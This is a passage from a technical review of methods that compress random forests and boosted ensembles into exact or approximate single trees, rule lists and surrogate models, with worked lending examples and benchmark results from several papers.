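|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | repay | default | default |
| 30 or over | repay | repay | default |

A region is any rectangular block of cells, from a single cell to the whole table. For example, applicants under 30 with debts above $20,000 form a region of two cells. If variable j has h_j thresholds, the totals are:

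```
cells   = Π_j (h_j + 1)
regions = Π_j (h_j + 1)(h_j + 2) / 2
```

The example has 3 × 6 = 18 regions.

### Finding the smallest tree

The algorithm uses dynamic programming, which breaks a problem into smaller ones, solves each of them once and stores the answer. Here the smaller problems are regions. The depth of the best tree for a region is:

```
depth(region) = 0                                            if all its cells have one class
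depth(region) = min over splits [ 1 + max( depth(left), depth(right) ) ]     otherwise
```

The whole table allows three first splits. Splitting on age separates the two rows, and each row needs one more test, so the total depth is 2. Splitting on debt at $20,000 leaves a low-debt side where everyone repays and a high-debt side of four cells that needs two more tests, so the total depth is 3. Splitting on debt at $40,000 also gives a depth of 3. The best tree therefore tests age first, then compares debt with $20,000 for younger applicants and with $40,000 for older ones. It has four leaves, while the forest's three trees have six in total.

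Storing answers helps because the same region comes up repeatedly. For example, the algorithm reaches applicants under 30 with debts above $20,000 whether it splits on age or on debt first. It also uses the fact that a region never needs a deeper tree than a larger region that contains it. After the $20,000 split, the high-debt side needs the deeper tree. Lowering the threshold would only enlarge that side, so the algorithm can skip all lower thresholds, which lets it find the best threshold by binary search. This shortcut works only for minimising depth. To minimise the number of leaves, the algorithm has to try every threshold.

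### Why the problem is NP-hard

Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows polynomially with its size. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer prove this using 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. An instance of 3-SAT has k clauses, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all of them.

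The construction turns each of the formula's k clauses into a tree of depth three that tests the clause's three variables. The tree predicts "false" at the one leaf where the clause is violated and "true" at the other seven. The construction then adds k − 1 trees that always predict "false". A majority of the 2k − 1 trees is k votes, so the forest predicts "true" only if every clause is satisfied.

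If no assignment satisfies all the clauses, the forest predicts "false" everywhere, and the smallest equivalent tree is a single leaf marked "false". Otherwise, the smallest tree is different. A fast method for finding the smallest tree would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. Checking whether a forest and a tree are equivalent is also hard, because comparing this forest with a single "false" leaf determines whether the clauses can be satisfied.

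Comparing two single trees is much easier, and Vidal and Ferry note that it takes only polynomial time. A program can take every pair of leaves, one from each tree, and compare their classes if some input reaches both. Two trees with 500 leaves each have 250,000 pairs. In a forest of ten trees with eight leaves each, an input reaches one leaf in every tree, so there are up to 8¹⁰, or about a billion, combinations of leaves.

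The single tree never has to be deeper than the sum of the depths of the forest's trees. Replacing every leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second, then every leaf of the result with a copy of the third, and so on, produces a tree of that depth. For ten trees of depth three, the longest path has 30 tests.

The number of leaves can be a bigger problem. *Free Lunch in the Forest* (Emine, Forel and colleagues, 2024) points out that an exact tree can grow exponentially large. Voting is one reason, since a single tree can record votes only by branching. Suppose nine trees each test a different yes-or-no variable and the majority wins. The forest has 18 leaves. A single tree must keep testing until five answers agree, and it needs 252 leaves to cover every way this can happen. To replace 19 such trees, it needs 184,756.

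### The experiment

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer tested the algorithm on six data sets, chosen because a ten-tree forest clearly outperformed a single tree from CART, a standard tree learner. Besides COMPAS and FICO, they used data sets on breast cancer, diabetes and wheat seeds, and HTRU2, which contains radio signals that may come from pulsars. They grouped continuous variables into ten levels. For each data set, they trained ten forests using ten-fold cross-validation, in which each case is used for testing once. Each forest had ten trees with a maximum depth of three.

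The table gives the average number of leaves. "Least depth" and "fewest leaves" are separate runs of the algorithm with different goals.

| Data set | Cases | Variables | Forest | Exact tree, least depth | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Pruned tree, least depth | Pruned tree, fewest leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 683 | 9 | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 890.1 | 35.9 | 23.1 |
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 12 | 46.7 | 119.9 | 37.1 | 31.2 | 11.4 |
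| FICO | 10,459 | 17 | 47.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 15.8 | 12.0 |
| HTRU2 | 17,898 | 8 | 42.6 | 20.2 | 11.9 | 13.2 | 6.4 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 53.7 | 460.1 | 169.7 | 79.0 | 30.7 |
| Seeds | 210 | 7 | 55.7 | 450.9 | 214.6 | 21.5 | 14.2 |
| Average | | | 51.2 | 567.0 | 227.1 | 32.8 | 16.3 |

The forests have 51.2 leaves on average. The exact trees have 567.0 when the algorithm minimises depth and 227.1 when it minimises leaves. Much of the gap between those two figures is avoidable, because minimising only depth can leave unnecessary splits on the shorter branches. When the researchers minimised depth first and then chose the tree with the fewest leaves at that depth, the trees averaged 266.4 leaves and the average depth stayed at 9.3. Minimising leaves alone raised the average depth to 11.8.

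The averages also hide a large difference between data sets. On COMPAS, FICO and HTRU2, all with more than 5,000 cases, the exact tree with the fewest leaves is smaller than the forest it replaces. On the other three, each with fewer than 800 cases, the smallest exact tree has between 170 and 890 leaves. The researchers observed that with more data, the trees in a forest vary less and use fewer distinct thresholds, which would explain part of the difference. COMPAS and FICO also have only yes-or-no variables in this version, so they have fewer cells. Even so, the smallest exact tree for FICO had from 4 to 107 leaves, depending on which 90% of the data was used to train the forest.

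### Regions without data

Most of the leaves in the large trees cover inputs that do not occur in the data. If each of the nine variables has five thresholds, they divide the input space into 6⁹, or about ten million, cells. The 683 patients in the breast cancer data occupy at most 683 of them. The forest still makes a prediction in every empty cell, and an exact tree has to reproduce all of these predictions. They can vary irregularly because they come from combinations of test results that no patient in the training data had.

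Some of these inputs are impossible. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* gives the example of a pregnant man. In *PINE*, Yajima and Matsui (2026) found similar cases among the inputs that exact methods have to preserve. One case, for the COMPAS data, was a defendant with both no prior offences and more than three. Another, for the Adult data, was a person who had never married but was recorded as a wife, and whose education was both preschool level and 13.5 years long.

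Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer therefore prune the exact tree. Working from the bottom up, they remove any split that has no training cases on one side and keep the branch that has cases. Pruning reduces the average size from 567.0 to 32.8 leaves for the trees of least depth, and from 227.1 to 16.3 for those with the fewest leaves.

Average accuracy falls only from 0.804 to 0.803 in both runs. It is the same to three decimal places on COMPAS, FICO and HTRU2, and rises slightly on diabetes. Accuracy falls most on breast cancer, from 0.953 to 0.946 for the trees of least depth (about five more errors among the 683 patients) and to 0.943 for the trees with the fewest leaves.

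### What the pruned tree no longer guarantees

The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on every training case, because pruning removes only branches that no training case reaches, but it may disagree on other cases. In the lending example, suppose nobody under 30 in the training data had a debt above $20,000. Pruning removes the debt test for applicants under 30, and the tree predicts that all of them will repay. If a 28-year-old with a debt of $25,000 applies, the forest predicts default and the pruned tree predicts repayment.

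Something similar must have happened in the breast cancer experiment. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points, so the forest and the pruned tree must disagree on at least 0.7% of test patients. These patients all fall into branches that pruning removed, so real patients can fall into a branch that has no training cases. The published results give the pruned trees' accuracy but not their fidelity on the test patients.

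How much this matters when the tree replaces the forest is debatable. In an empty region, the forest has no more evidence than the pruned tree does, so copying the forest there does not necessarily improve predictions. But a region can be empty because such cases are impossible or because they are rare, and the pruning rule treats both the same way. If a hospital sees few young patients with a disease, pruning might remove the branch that applies to them. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer leave open what these regions contribute to a forest's ability to predict new cases.

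Pruning matters more if the tree is a surrogate or the basis for an audit. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the forest ever gives different predictions to two applicants who differ only in sex. A program can check every pair of leaves in the exact tree, and the answer will hold for the forest on all inputs. If the tree has been pruned, the answer is guaranteed only for the pruned tree.

### Whether a tree with several hundred leaves is readable

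A large exact tree can still explain individual decisions. The average depth is 9.3, so an applicant's path has at most about nine tests, whereas tracing her through the forest takes up to 30 tests and a count of ten votes. But some of those nine tests may only separate real applicants from impossible ones, so the path can include reasons that are irrelevant to people like her.

Understanding the whole model is much harder. To see how age affects predictions, a reader would have to find every node that tests age and work out which applicants reach it. This is feasible for an average HTRU2 tree, with 12 leaves, and perhaps for the COMPAS and FICO trees, with about 40, but not for the breast cancer tree, with 890. *PACE* (2026), a paper on compressing ensembles, also warns that an exact tree may still be too large to count as a simplification. Marking each leaf with the number of training cases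 that reach it would help, since a reader could skip the empty leaves without deleting them.

The forests in the experiment were also small. With about 51 leaves, all ten trees fit on a page, and the hard part is working out how their votes combine. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an exact copy of a 500-tree forest with deeper trees would be readable.

### How cost grows with the number of variables

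In tests on subsets of the FICO data, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer found that running time grew exponentially with the number of variables. The number of trees, which they varied from 3 to 20, had much less effect.

Each additional yes-or-no variable triples the number of regions, because a region can include "yes", "no" or both. A variable with five thresholds multiplies the number by 21. This is why the breast cancer dataset, with only nine variables, took an average of 39 seconds when the algorithm minimised depth, while FICO, with 17 yes-or-no variables, took 0.05 seconds. Minimising leaves on the breast cancer dataset took 23 minutes.

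For larger problems, the researchers propose a faster version that still guarantees a tree equivalent to the forest, but not the smallest one. In each region, it samples 1,000 cells and chooses the split that best separates their classes. If all the sampled cells have the same class, an optimisation solver either proves that every cell in the region has that class or finds one that doesn't, in which case the splitting continues. This version averaged 0.28 seconds on the six data sets, and its trees were 23% deeper than the shallowest equivalent trees and had 20% more leaves than those with the fewest leaves. It finished in under a minute on a data set with 50 variables and more than 130,000 cases.

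### Later methods, including those for boosted trees

A boosted ensemble of trees also gives one prediction per cell, although its trees have different weights. Vidal and Ferry say the born-again method can therefore convert boosted models too. Later researchers have mostly used other methods. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) proposes a single tree whose tests can each combine several variables. This tree may need fewer tests, but each one is harder to read than a single-variable test such as "age over 30?".

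Emine and colleagues keep the ensemble but make it smaller. Their method, FIPE, removes trees and changes the weights of the remaining ones without altering the predicted class for any input:

1. Find a small set of trees and weights that reproduces the full ensemble's predictions on a finite list of inputs.
2. Use a solver to search all possible inputs for one on which the small and full ensembles disagree.
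3. Add any such inputs to the list and repeat. If the solver proves that there are none, stop.

FIPE was tested on boosted ensembles of 50 to 1,000 trees on 11 data sets. It reduced ensembles of 1,000 trees to 79 on average, to 18 on FICO and to 13 on COMPAS. COMPAS has only 12 yes-or-no variables here, so many of the 1,000 trees were probably near-duplicates. The COMPAS run took about ten minutes, and the slowest runs took more than seven hours. Three older pruning methods, which had to keep the same number of trees but did not have to preserve predictions, agreed with the full ensemble on less than 88% of test cases on average.

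Yajima and Matsui modify FIPE to ignore unlikely inputs. Their method, PINE, scores an input's plausibility by how often pairs of related values occur together in the training data. It then uses separate cases to set a cut-off so that a new case from the same population has at least a 1 − α probability of falling within the plausible region. The smaller ensemble must match the original everywhere in that region. With α at 0.05, a new applicant has at least a 95% chance of receiving the same prediction from both ensembles, while the pruned born-again tree has no such guarantee. PINE's guarantee weakens if the population changes.

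On the diabetes data, with boosted ensembles of 30 trees, FIPE removed 17% of the trees and PINE removed 23% at α = 0.05, and neither changed any predictions on the test cases. At α = 0.8, PINE removed 55% and fidelity was still 98.3%, although the guarantee then covered only 20% of new cases. Across 12 data sets, raising the maximum tree depth from two to five reduced the share of trees removed at α = 0.8 from 67% to 34% and increased the average running time from 4 seconds to more than 15 minutes. At depth five, PINE removed almost nothing on half of the data sets. The largest ensembles in these tests had 50 trees.

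Vidal and Ferry describe a 2026 method by Akkerman and colleagues that requires the new ensemble to match the original only where inputs are plausible and the original is confident. The method can also create new trees that each replace several old ones. All of these pruning methods still produce ensembles, so a reader has to combine the votes of 13 or 79 trees. Vidal and Ferry note that the born-again algorithm could also be restricted to a chosen region of inputs. A lender could then have, for example, a single tree that exactly matches the original ensemble for all applicants aged 18 to 80 with debts below $100,000, and would know when an application falls outside that range.

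A lender could also run FIPE first and then convert the smaller ensemble into one tree. Both steps preserve every predicted class, so the result would be exact. The conversion would usually be faster, because an ensemble with fewer trees usually has fewer thresholds and therefore fewer regions to search. The tree would be no smaller than without FIPE, because the size of the smallest tree depends only on the predictions, which FIPE doesn't change.

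## Twelve ways to approximate a random forest, compared on 67 data sets

An exact copy of a forest can need hundreds of leaves. A modeller who accepts some disagreement with the forest can instead limit the student's size in advance and look for the best copy within that limit. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared 12 ways to do this on 11 simulated problems and 67 public data sets. For comparison, they also fitted an ordinary decision tree to the observed outcomes, without using the forest.

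No method did best on every measure. Small trees with a linear model in each leaf matched the forest most closely when the outcome was a number, and short rule lists matched it most closely when the outcome was a class. Neither kind of student was the smallest or the closest to the forest in the variables it used.

### Design of the comparison

Of the 67 data sets, 28 have a numerical outcome (regression) and 39 have classes (classification). After cleaning, the regression sets had between 97 and 577,601 cases and the classification sets between 55 and 5,000. The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation. They also ran simulations, 100 times each, in which they generated the outcomes themselves, so they knew which variables affected the outcome and which were noise.

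The researchers grew 500 trees for every forest, choosing each split from a random subset of the variables. The size of the subset was the square root of the total number of variables (10 out of 100, for example). They set the minimum node size to 10% of the training cases.

They also tried to keep the students similar in size. Most of the trees had to have at least 10% of the training cases in every leaf, which allows at most ten leaves and nine splits. Two of the rule methods, inTrees and RuleFit, have no such setting, so the researchers capped the total number of conditions at about nine.

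For regression, the researchers measured fidelity as the root mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the forest's. For classification, they used the share of test cases on which the student and the forest predicted different classes. They then ranked the methods on each data set. Ranks show which method did better but not by how much, so a method can have the best average rank even if its advantage is tiny.

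### Fitting a readable model to the forest's predictions

Six of the 12 methods fit a tree or a linear model to the forest's predictions, an approach that the researchers call oracle coaching. The simplest tree version uses CART:

1. Record the forest's prediction for every training case.
2. For every variable and threshold, split the cases in two and compute how much the split reduces the variance of the forest's predictions. For classes, use a measure of how mixed the predicted classes are.
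3. Keep the best split and repeat within each half, until any further split would leave a leaf with too few cases.
4. Give each leaf the average of the forest's predictions for its cases, or the most common predicted class.

Each leaf holds a single value, so the tree can follow a gradual trend only in steps. Suppose the forest's prediction rises in a straight line with one variable, whose values are evenly spread. A tree with k equal leaves then has an R squared of 1 − 1/k², which is 0.75 for two leaves and 0.99 for ten. The fit is much worse with several variables. If the prediction is the sum of five such variables, a tree that splits three of them in half has eight leaves and an R squared of only 0.45. Halving any of those leaves again would break the 10% rule.

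SLIM avoids this problem by putting a small model in each leaf. Hu, Chen and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo developed it in *Surrogate Locally-Interpretable Models with Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2020). For each possible split, SLIM fits an additive model to the forest's predictions on each side and adds up the two models' squared errors. It keeps the split with the lowest total, and stops when the best split no longer reduces the error by enough. In the five-variable example, SLIM would not need to split, because one linear model fits perfectly. It needs splits only where a variable's effect changes, for example if debt matters more for younger applicants.

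GUIDE also puts linear models in its leaves, but it picks the splitting variable with a statistical test before looking for a threshold. CART and SLIM search for the variable and threshold together, which favours variables with many possible thresholds. CTree and MOB also pick the variable with a test, and in this study their leaves held single values. The sixth method is a plain linear regression on the forest's predictions, which adds variables one at a time as long as they improve the fit.

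### Choosing or building a representative tree

A modeller can also take one of the forest's own trees. The most representative tree, or MRT, is the tree with the smallest average distance to all the others. The comparison measured distance by the variables that the trees use and how high up they use them. Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, give the formula:

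```
U(v)           = [ Σ over splits on v of 1 / 2^(depth − 1) ] / depth of the tree
distance(A, B) = Σ over variables v of ( U_A(v) − U_B(v) )²
```

The top split has depth 1 and so a weight of 1, a split directly below it has a weight of 0.5, and so on. Take a forest of three trees with two splits each:

| Tree | Top split | Lower split | U(age) | U(debt) | U(income) | Average distance to the others |
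|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | age | debt | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| B | debt | age | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 |
| C | age | income | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.250 |

Tree A is the MRT. The distance ignores thresholds and predictions, so a tree that splits on age at 30 counts as identical to one that splits on age at 60. An MRT can therefore use typical variables and still predict quite differently from the forest.

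Kronziel points out in *Artificial Representative Trees as Interpretable Surrogates for Random Forests* that MRTs also inherit useless splits. At some nodes the random subset contains only noise variables, and the tree has to split on one of them. In one of the simulations, five of 100 variables affect the outcome and each node draws ten. The chance of drawing none of the five is about 58% at any node, including the top one, so a reader who assumes the top split uses the most important variable would usually be misled.

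The artificial representative tree, or ART, is an attempt to fix this by building a new tree out of the forest's splits. *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) and Kronziel describe the same procedure:

1. Collect the splits that occur in the forest. Optionally, keep only those on important variables. The 2026 comparison used Boruta, an algorithm that tests whether each variable is relevant.
2. Build every possible tree with a single split, measure its average distance to the forest's trees, and keep the closest.
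3. Build every tree that adds one more split to it, and again keep the closest.
4. Stop when another split no longer brings the tree closer to the forest, unless the distance stays the same and the predictions improve.

Each leaf of an ART predicts the average observed outcome, or the most common observed class, of its training cases. The leaves don't use the forest's predictions, so an ART copies only the forest's choice of variables.

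### Extracting rules from the forest or learning new ones

Every path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a rule, such as "if age is under 30 and debt is above $20,000, predict default". A forest of 500 trees contains thousands of them. The inTrees method collects these rules and removes conditions that make no difference. It then picks the rule with the lowest error on the observed outcomes, breaking ties in favor of rules that cover more cases and have fewer conditions. It sets aside the cases that rule covers, evaluates the remaining rules on the rest, and picks again. The result is an ordered list in which the first rule that fits a new case gives the prediction, and a default applies if none fits.

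SIRUS, node harvest and RuleFit don't reuse the forest's rules. In this study each of them grew new trees on the forest's predictions and took its rules from those. They differ in which rules they keep and how they combine them:

- SIRUS allows thresholds only at a few quantiles, so that the same rule recurs in many trees, and keeps the most frequent rules. Each rule gives one value if a case satisfies it and another if not. The prediction is an intercept plus a weighted sum of these values.
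- Node harvest gives each rule a weight of zero or more, chosen to minimise squared error. The prediction is the weighted average over the rules that the case satisfies.
- RuleFit treats each rule as a yes-or-no variable in a regression that also contains the original variables. A penalty on the coefficients removes most of the terms.

Suppose the forest predicts what share of a loan the lender will lose. It predicts 0.30 on average for applicants under 30 and 0.15 for older ones, and 0.40 for debts above $20,000 and 0.10 for smaller ones. The average for all applicants is 0.20. With made-up weights, the three methods would score a 25-year-old with a debt of $10,000 as follows:

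```
SIRUS         −0.02 + 0.6 × 0.10 (small debt) + 0.5 × 0.30 (under 30)        = 0.19
Node harvest   0.6 × 0.20 (all applicants) + 0.4 × 0.30 (under 30)           = 0.24
RuleFit        0.10 + 0.12 (under 30) + 0.004 × 10 (debt in $1,000s)         = 0.26
```

Each rule is easy to read, but several can apply to the same case, and the prediction then depends on all of them. Only the inTrees list uses a single rule for each prediction, although that rule applies only when no earlier rule does.

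### Results on the benchmark data

The table shows which methods had the best results on the 67 benchmark sets.

| Aim | Regression (28 data sets) | Classification (39 data sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | SLIM | inTrees, then CTree and the CART student |
| Use of the same variables as the forest | MRT, then SIRUS | MRT, then inTrees |
| Fewest splits or conditions | ART | ART, with CTree close behind |
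| Accuracy | SLIM | inTrees, then RuleFit |

SLIM had the highest fidelity on 23 of the 28 regression sets. The linear model was among the best three on 14 sets but beat SLIM on only three of them. Mairhöfer and colleagues therefore suggest that the forest's predictions are close to linear on a fair number of these data sets. In that case, they prefer the linear model because a reader has to learn only one set of coefficients instead of a different set for each leaf. SLIM's advantage was larger on data sets where the forest was much more accurate than a linear model.

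In classification, inTrees had the best average rank for fidelity. It did particularly well on the 13 smallest data sets and on the 13 with the most variables. The CART student led on the 13 largest, and CTree led on the 13 with the fewest variables. The researchers treat these patterns only as descriptive.

One simulation helps to explain why rules can beat trees. Its outcome depends on whether exactly one of two yes-or-no variables is "yes", the same pattern as in the four-group example of Marx and colleagues, and 18 other variables are noise. CART evaluates one split at a time, and splitting on either relevant variable alone leaves both halves about as mixed as before, so CART's criterion does not favor those two variables over the noise. The complete rule, "yes on one and no on the other", has a very low error, and inTrees can pick it if it occurs anywhere in 500 trees. inTrees was the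 most accurate method in this simulation, and both inTrees and ART used the two relevant variables and no others.

The same method was among the least accurate in regression, perhaps partly because of how the researchers adapted it. For classification they used the original selection procedure, but for regression they sorted the rules by error, coverage and length and kept them in that order until they reached the limit on conditions. Several of the few rules kept this way may cover the same cases, leaving the remaining cases to the default prediction.

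ART's trees were the smallest, with three or four splits in the regression simulations and two to five in the classification ones. The other tree students mostly had fewer than ten splits. Node harvest reached a median of 103 splits and the linear model 77 coefficients. The MRT had 330 splits in one simulation and 671 in another, which is hard to reconcile with the 10% minimum node size. Nodes at the same depth share no cases, so at most ten can each hold 10% of the data, and 671 splits would need a tree more than 67 levels deep. Mairhöfer and colleagues elsewhere call the forest's trees unconstrained, so the limit may not have worked as described. The limit matters because a forest of shallow trees is probably easier to copy than one of deep trees.

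### Whether the forest helped the tree

The CART student and the reference tree were built using the same software and settings. They differed only in that the student learned from the forest's predictions and the reference tree from the observed outcomes, so comparing them shows the effect of learning from the forest.

Training the CART tree on the forest's predictions improved its fidelity in most settings. In the regression simulations, the reference tree, but not the CART student, was one of the four methods that usually deviated most from the forest. On the classification benchmarks, the student ranked third for fidelity, ahead of the reference tree. The exception was a simulation of recognising digits from a faulty display, with 17 noise variables added. There the reference tree agreed with the forest more often than any of the students did, although it had never used the forest's predictions.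 Two models that both predict the outcome well will agree on many cases even if neither was trained on the other's predictions.

The evidence for higher accuracy is much weaker. The CART student was more accurate than the reference tree in the digit simulation without noise variables, but less accurate in the one with them. CTree, which also learned from the forest's predictions, was more accurate than both in each case. In a simulation with five large effects among 100 variables, the reference tree was more accurate than all 12 students.

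Mairhöfer and colleagues expected this last result because the reference tree was fitted directly to the outcomes. The forest's settings may also have contributed. In this simulation, each of the five variables adds 2 to the outcome when it is "yes". The forest's trees can choose from only ten variables at each node, so many of them never split on a given one of the five and predict the same value whether it is "yes" or "no". If half the trees split on it, the forest's predictions for the two groups will be about 1 apart instead of 2. A student that averages the forest's predictions in each leaf will reproduce that smaller gap. The reference tree, by contrast, considers all 100 variables at every node and averages the outcomes themselves.

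A teacher that filters out wrong labels may also help a small tree less than it helped Ba and Caruana's large network, because a leaf that averages many training cases already removes most of the noise. If a leaf holds 100 of 1,000 training cases and the noise in each outcome has a standard deviation of 1, the leaf's average has a standard error of only 0.1.

On the regression benchmarks, SLIM, GUIDE and the linear model all learned from the forest and were more accurate than the reference tree. However, they are also different kinds of model from that tree. The comparison did not include a SLIM tree fitted directly to the outcomes, which might have done as well or better. In classification, the most faithful method, inTrees, took rules from the forest but chose among them by their error on the observed outcomes, so the forest helped by supplying good candidate rules rather than predictions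 to copy.

Kronziel found a similar split between fidelity and accuracy in some early simulations. Decision trees used as surrogates matched the forest's predictions better than ARTs did, but they predicted the outcomes less accurately and used more noise variables. Together, these results support training a ten-leaf tree on the forest's predictions if the aim is to explain the forest. A lender who wants a ten-leaf tree to replace the forest should also fit one directly to the repayment records and compare the two.

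### Matching predictions with different variables

In the example of age and credit history, the two variables always went together, so a surrogate could use the wrong one with perfect fidelity. Even when the correlation is weaker, a surrogate that uses the wrong variable can come close to perfect fidelity.

Suppose a forest scores loan applicants, and half of its trees split only on income and the other half only on savings. Measure both variables in standard deviations from their averages, and assume that the forest's score is roughly their mean, (income + savings) / 2. Now fit a linear student that uses income alone. If the correlation between income and savings is r, the best such student and its fidelity are:

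```
student's score = (1 + r)/2 × income
R squared       = (1 + r)/2
```

With a correlation of 0.9, the student's R squared is 0.95, even though it ignores half of what the forest relies on. With a correlation of 0.3, the R squared is 0.65. (Kronziel and colleagues used correlations of 0.9 and 0.3 in their simulations.)

The student's R squared of 0.95 means it predicts the forest's scores well, but the figure would mislead a reader in two ways. First, the student's formula implies that one more standard deviation of income raises the score by 0.95 and that savings have no effect, whereas in the forest one more standard deviation of either raises the score by 0.5. An applicant who followed the student's formula would see no point in saving more. Second, the student's fidelity depends on the correlation between income and savings staying the same. If the lender used the student in a region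 where the correlation was 0.3, its R squared would fall to about 0.51, even though neither model had changed.

Mairhöfer and colleagues measured structural similarity separately for this reason. For each tree in the forest, they computed the share of variables that either the tree or the student used but not both, then averaged over the trees. In the simulations with linear effects, the linear model matched the forest's predictions well but had low structural similarity. In the simulation where the outcome depends on exactly one of two variables being "yes", RuleFit had the highest fidelity but also used different variables from the forest. The MRT had the best structural similarity on the benchmarks but comparatively low fidelity in regression.

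The MRT's result was partly due to how the method works, since it picks the tree with the most typical use of variables and structural similarity measures almost the same thing. The measure is also flawed because it compares the student with individual trees rather than with the whole forest. In the lending example, the student that uses only income matches half of the trees perfectly and differs from the other half on both variables, so its average difference is 0.5. A better student that uses both income and savings differs from every tree on one variable out of two, so its average difference is also 0.5. This may partly explain why the linear model scored badly. If each tree uses a dozen variables but the whole forest uses 50, a linear model with 50 coefficients will differ from every tree on most of them.

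In a simulation with eight relevant variables and 92 noise variables, the MRT used all 100. The linear model used all eight relevant variables and 22 of the noise variables (23.9%), while node harvest used a median of seven relevant variables and no noise variables. Node harvest's selection is clearly better if the student will replace the forest. But an auditor might want to know if the forest itself splits on noise variables, and a student that leaves them out would make such a forest look more sensible than it is.

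### How much size buys in fidelity

Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, measured how SLIM's fidelity changes with the number of leaves. In one of their simulations, three variables between −1 and 1 determine the outcome:

```
y = x₁ + 4·x₂ + 3·x₂·x₃ + a little noise
```

The effect of x₂ grows steadily with x₃, which a linear model without their product cannot represent. SLIM therefore has to split x₃into intervals and fit a different slope for x₂ in each. The experiment used two teachers, a linear model that included the product x₂·x₃ and a boosted ensemble of trees built with XGBoost, a widely used program. It also varied the minimum improvement SLIM required to make a split.

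| Teacher | SLIM's average number of leaves | R squared with the teacher, on test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model with product term | 2.1 | 0.963 |
| Linear model with product term | 12.1 | 0.996 |
| Linear model with product term | 15.7 | 0.999 |
| XGBoost | 2.3 | 0.963 |
| XGBoost | 7.3 | 0.981 |
| XGBoost | 14.3 | 0.991 |

The pattern for the linear teacher follows from the formula. The product term accounts for 15% of the variance in y (ignoring the noise), and cutting x₃ into k equal slices reduces the unexplained part to 0.15/k². That gives an R squared of 0.9625 for two slices and 0.9994 for 16, very close to the measured values. The first split captures three quarters of what a linear model misses, and later splits add less and less.

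When XGBoost is the teacher, a student with 14 leaves fails to explain 0.9% of the variance, compared with under 0.1% for the linear teacher at about 16 leaves. XGBoost's predictions jump at its trees' thresholds, and the straight lines in SLIM's leaves can't follow every jump. Some of those jumps are probably errors, since XGBoost was less accurate on the test outcomes than the linear teacher (an R squared of 0.977 against 0.990). Failing to copy these errors lowers the student's fidelity, but may not make it less accurate.

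Fourteen leaves are also a lot to read. Each has an intercept and three slopes, so the student uses 56 coefficients and 13 thresholds to describe a relationship that has only three terms in the formula. For smooth interactions like this one, Herbinger and colleagues recommend at least comparing SLIM with an additive model that includes terms for some pairs of variables.

A modeller who accepts a larger model can also use more trees. Kronziel and colleagues grouped the trees of a 500-tree forest into one to ten clusters, took an MRT or built an ART for each cluster, and averaged the predictions. On 19 regression data sets, fidelity and accuracy generally improved as they added trees. The ART ensembles had fewer leaves than the MRT ensembles but, at the larger sizes, usually lower fidelity. Ensembles of randomly picked trees were often less faithful when small, but with more trees they came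 close to the chosen ones. Most of the gain at that point therefore seems to come from averaging several trees rather than from how they are chosen. But a reader then has to combine the predictions of up to ten trees.

### Missing results and what the size counts leave out

The classification comparison excluded six of the 12 methods: SLIM, GUIDE, MOB, SIRUS, node harvest and the linear model. The available software for most of them handled only numerical outcomes. SIRUS could handle two classes, but only three of the data sets had two classes in the form it needed. inTrees therefore came first among six methods, which did not include the strongest regression method. This limits how far the results apply to credit or criminal justice, where the prediction is usually a class.

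Other methods failed on particular data sets. Node harvest produced results for only 13 of the 28 regression sets, mainly because of numerical errors. ART exceeded the 24-hour limit in every fold on two large data sets and in seven of ten folds on a third, and RuleFit timed out completely on two. The researchers ranked each method only on the folds it finished, so failing on a difficult data set did not lower a method's rank. They report all the failures and advise caution in interpreting the incomplete results.

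The researchers also did not tune the methods to each data set or prune the CART student and the reference tree, and doing so might change the order of the methods. Two of the four, Laabs and Szymczak, had helped to develop ART, and five of the eight regression simulations came from the paper that introduced it. The results don't suggest that this favoured ART, which was rarely the best method except on size.

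The size counts are the weakest part of the comparison because they include a tree's splits but not the models in its leaves. On a data set with 20 variables, a SLIM tree with two splits has three leaves with up to 21 coefficients each, so a reader faces up to 65 numbers, including the two split points. The comparison counts this tree as two decisions, while an ART with three splits and only four leaf values counts as three. GUIDE often made no splits, so its size was zero even though it was a full linear regression. The size counts also affected the score that the researchers used to weigh accuracy against size, on which GUIDE did best. The researchers acknowledge the problem and call for a measure that counts splits, rules and coefficients together.

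Even a better count would measure readability only indirectly. A loan officer might find a linear formula with 20 coefficients easier or harder to use than nine splits. The comparison did not test any of the student models with people. Kronziel and colleagues say user studies are needed to find out whether small ensembles of representative trees help anyone understand a forest's predictions.

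## Whether the same teacher yields the same student twice

When several small students match a forest about equally well, chance can decide which one is chosen if the modeller trains them on randomly generated inputs. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) demonstrated this in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (published in *Machine Learning* in 2024), using a forest that predicts from mammogram findings whether a breast mass is malignant. They kept the forest fixed and repeated the same procedure 100 times, each time drawing 1,000 new synthetic patients and choosing the tree of depth three that best matched the forest on them. The most common tree came up 44 times. At least 64 of the 100 trees first tested whether the mass had an irregular shape, and at least 27 first tested whether it had a clear ("circumscribed") margin. A doctor using the tree to learn which finding the forest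 relied on most could therefore get either answer, depending on the draw.

In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) treat differences between students of the same teacher as a problem mainly for surrogates, because explanations that change with the random sample used to train the student tell the reader little about the forest.

### Making synthetic inputs for tables

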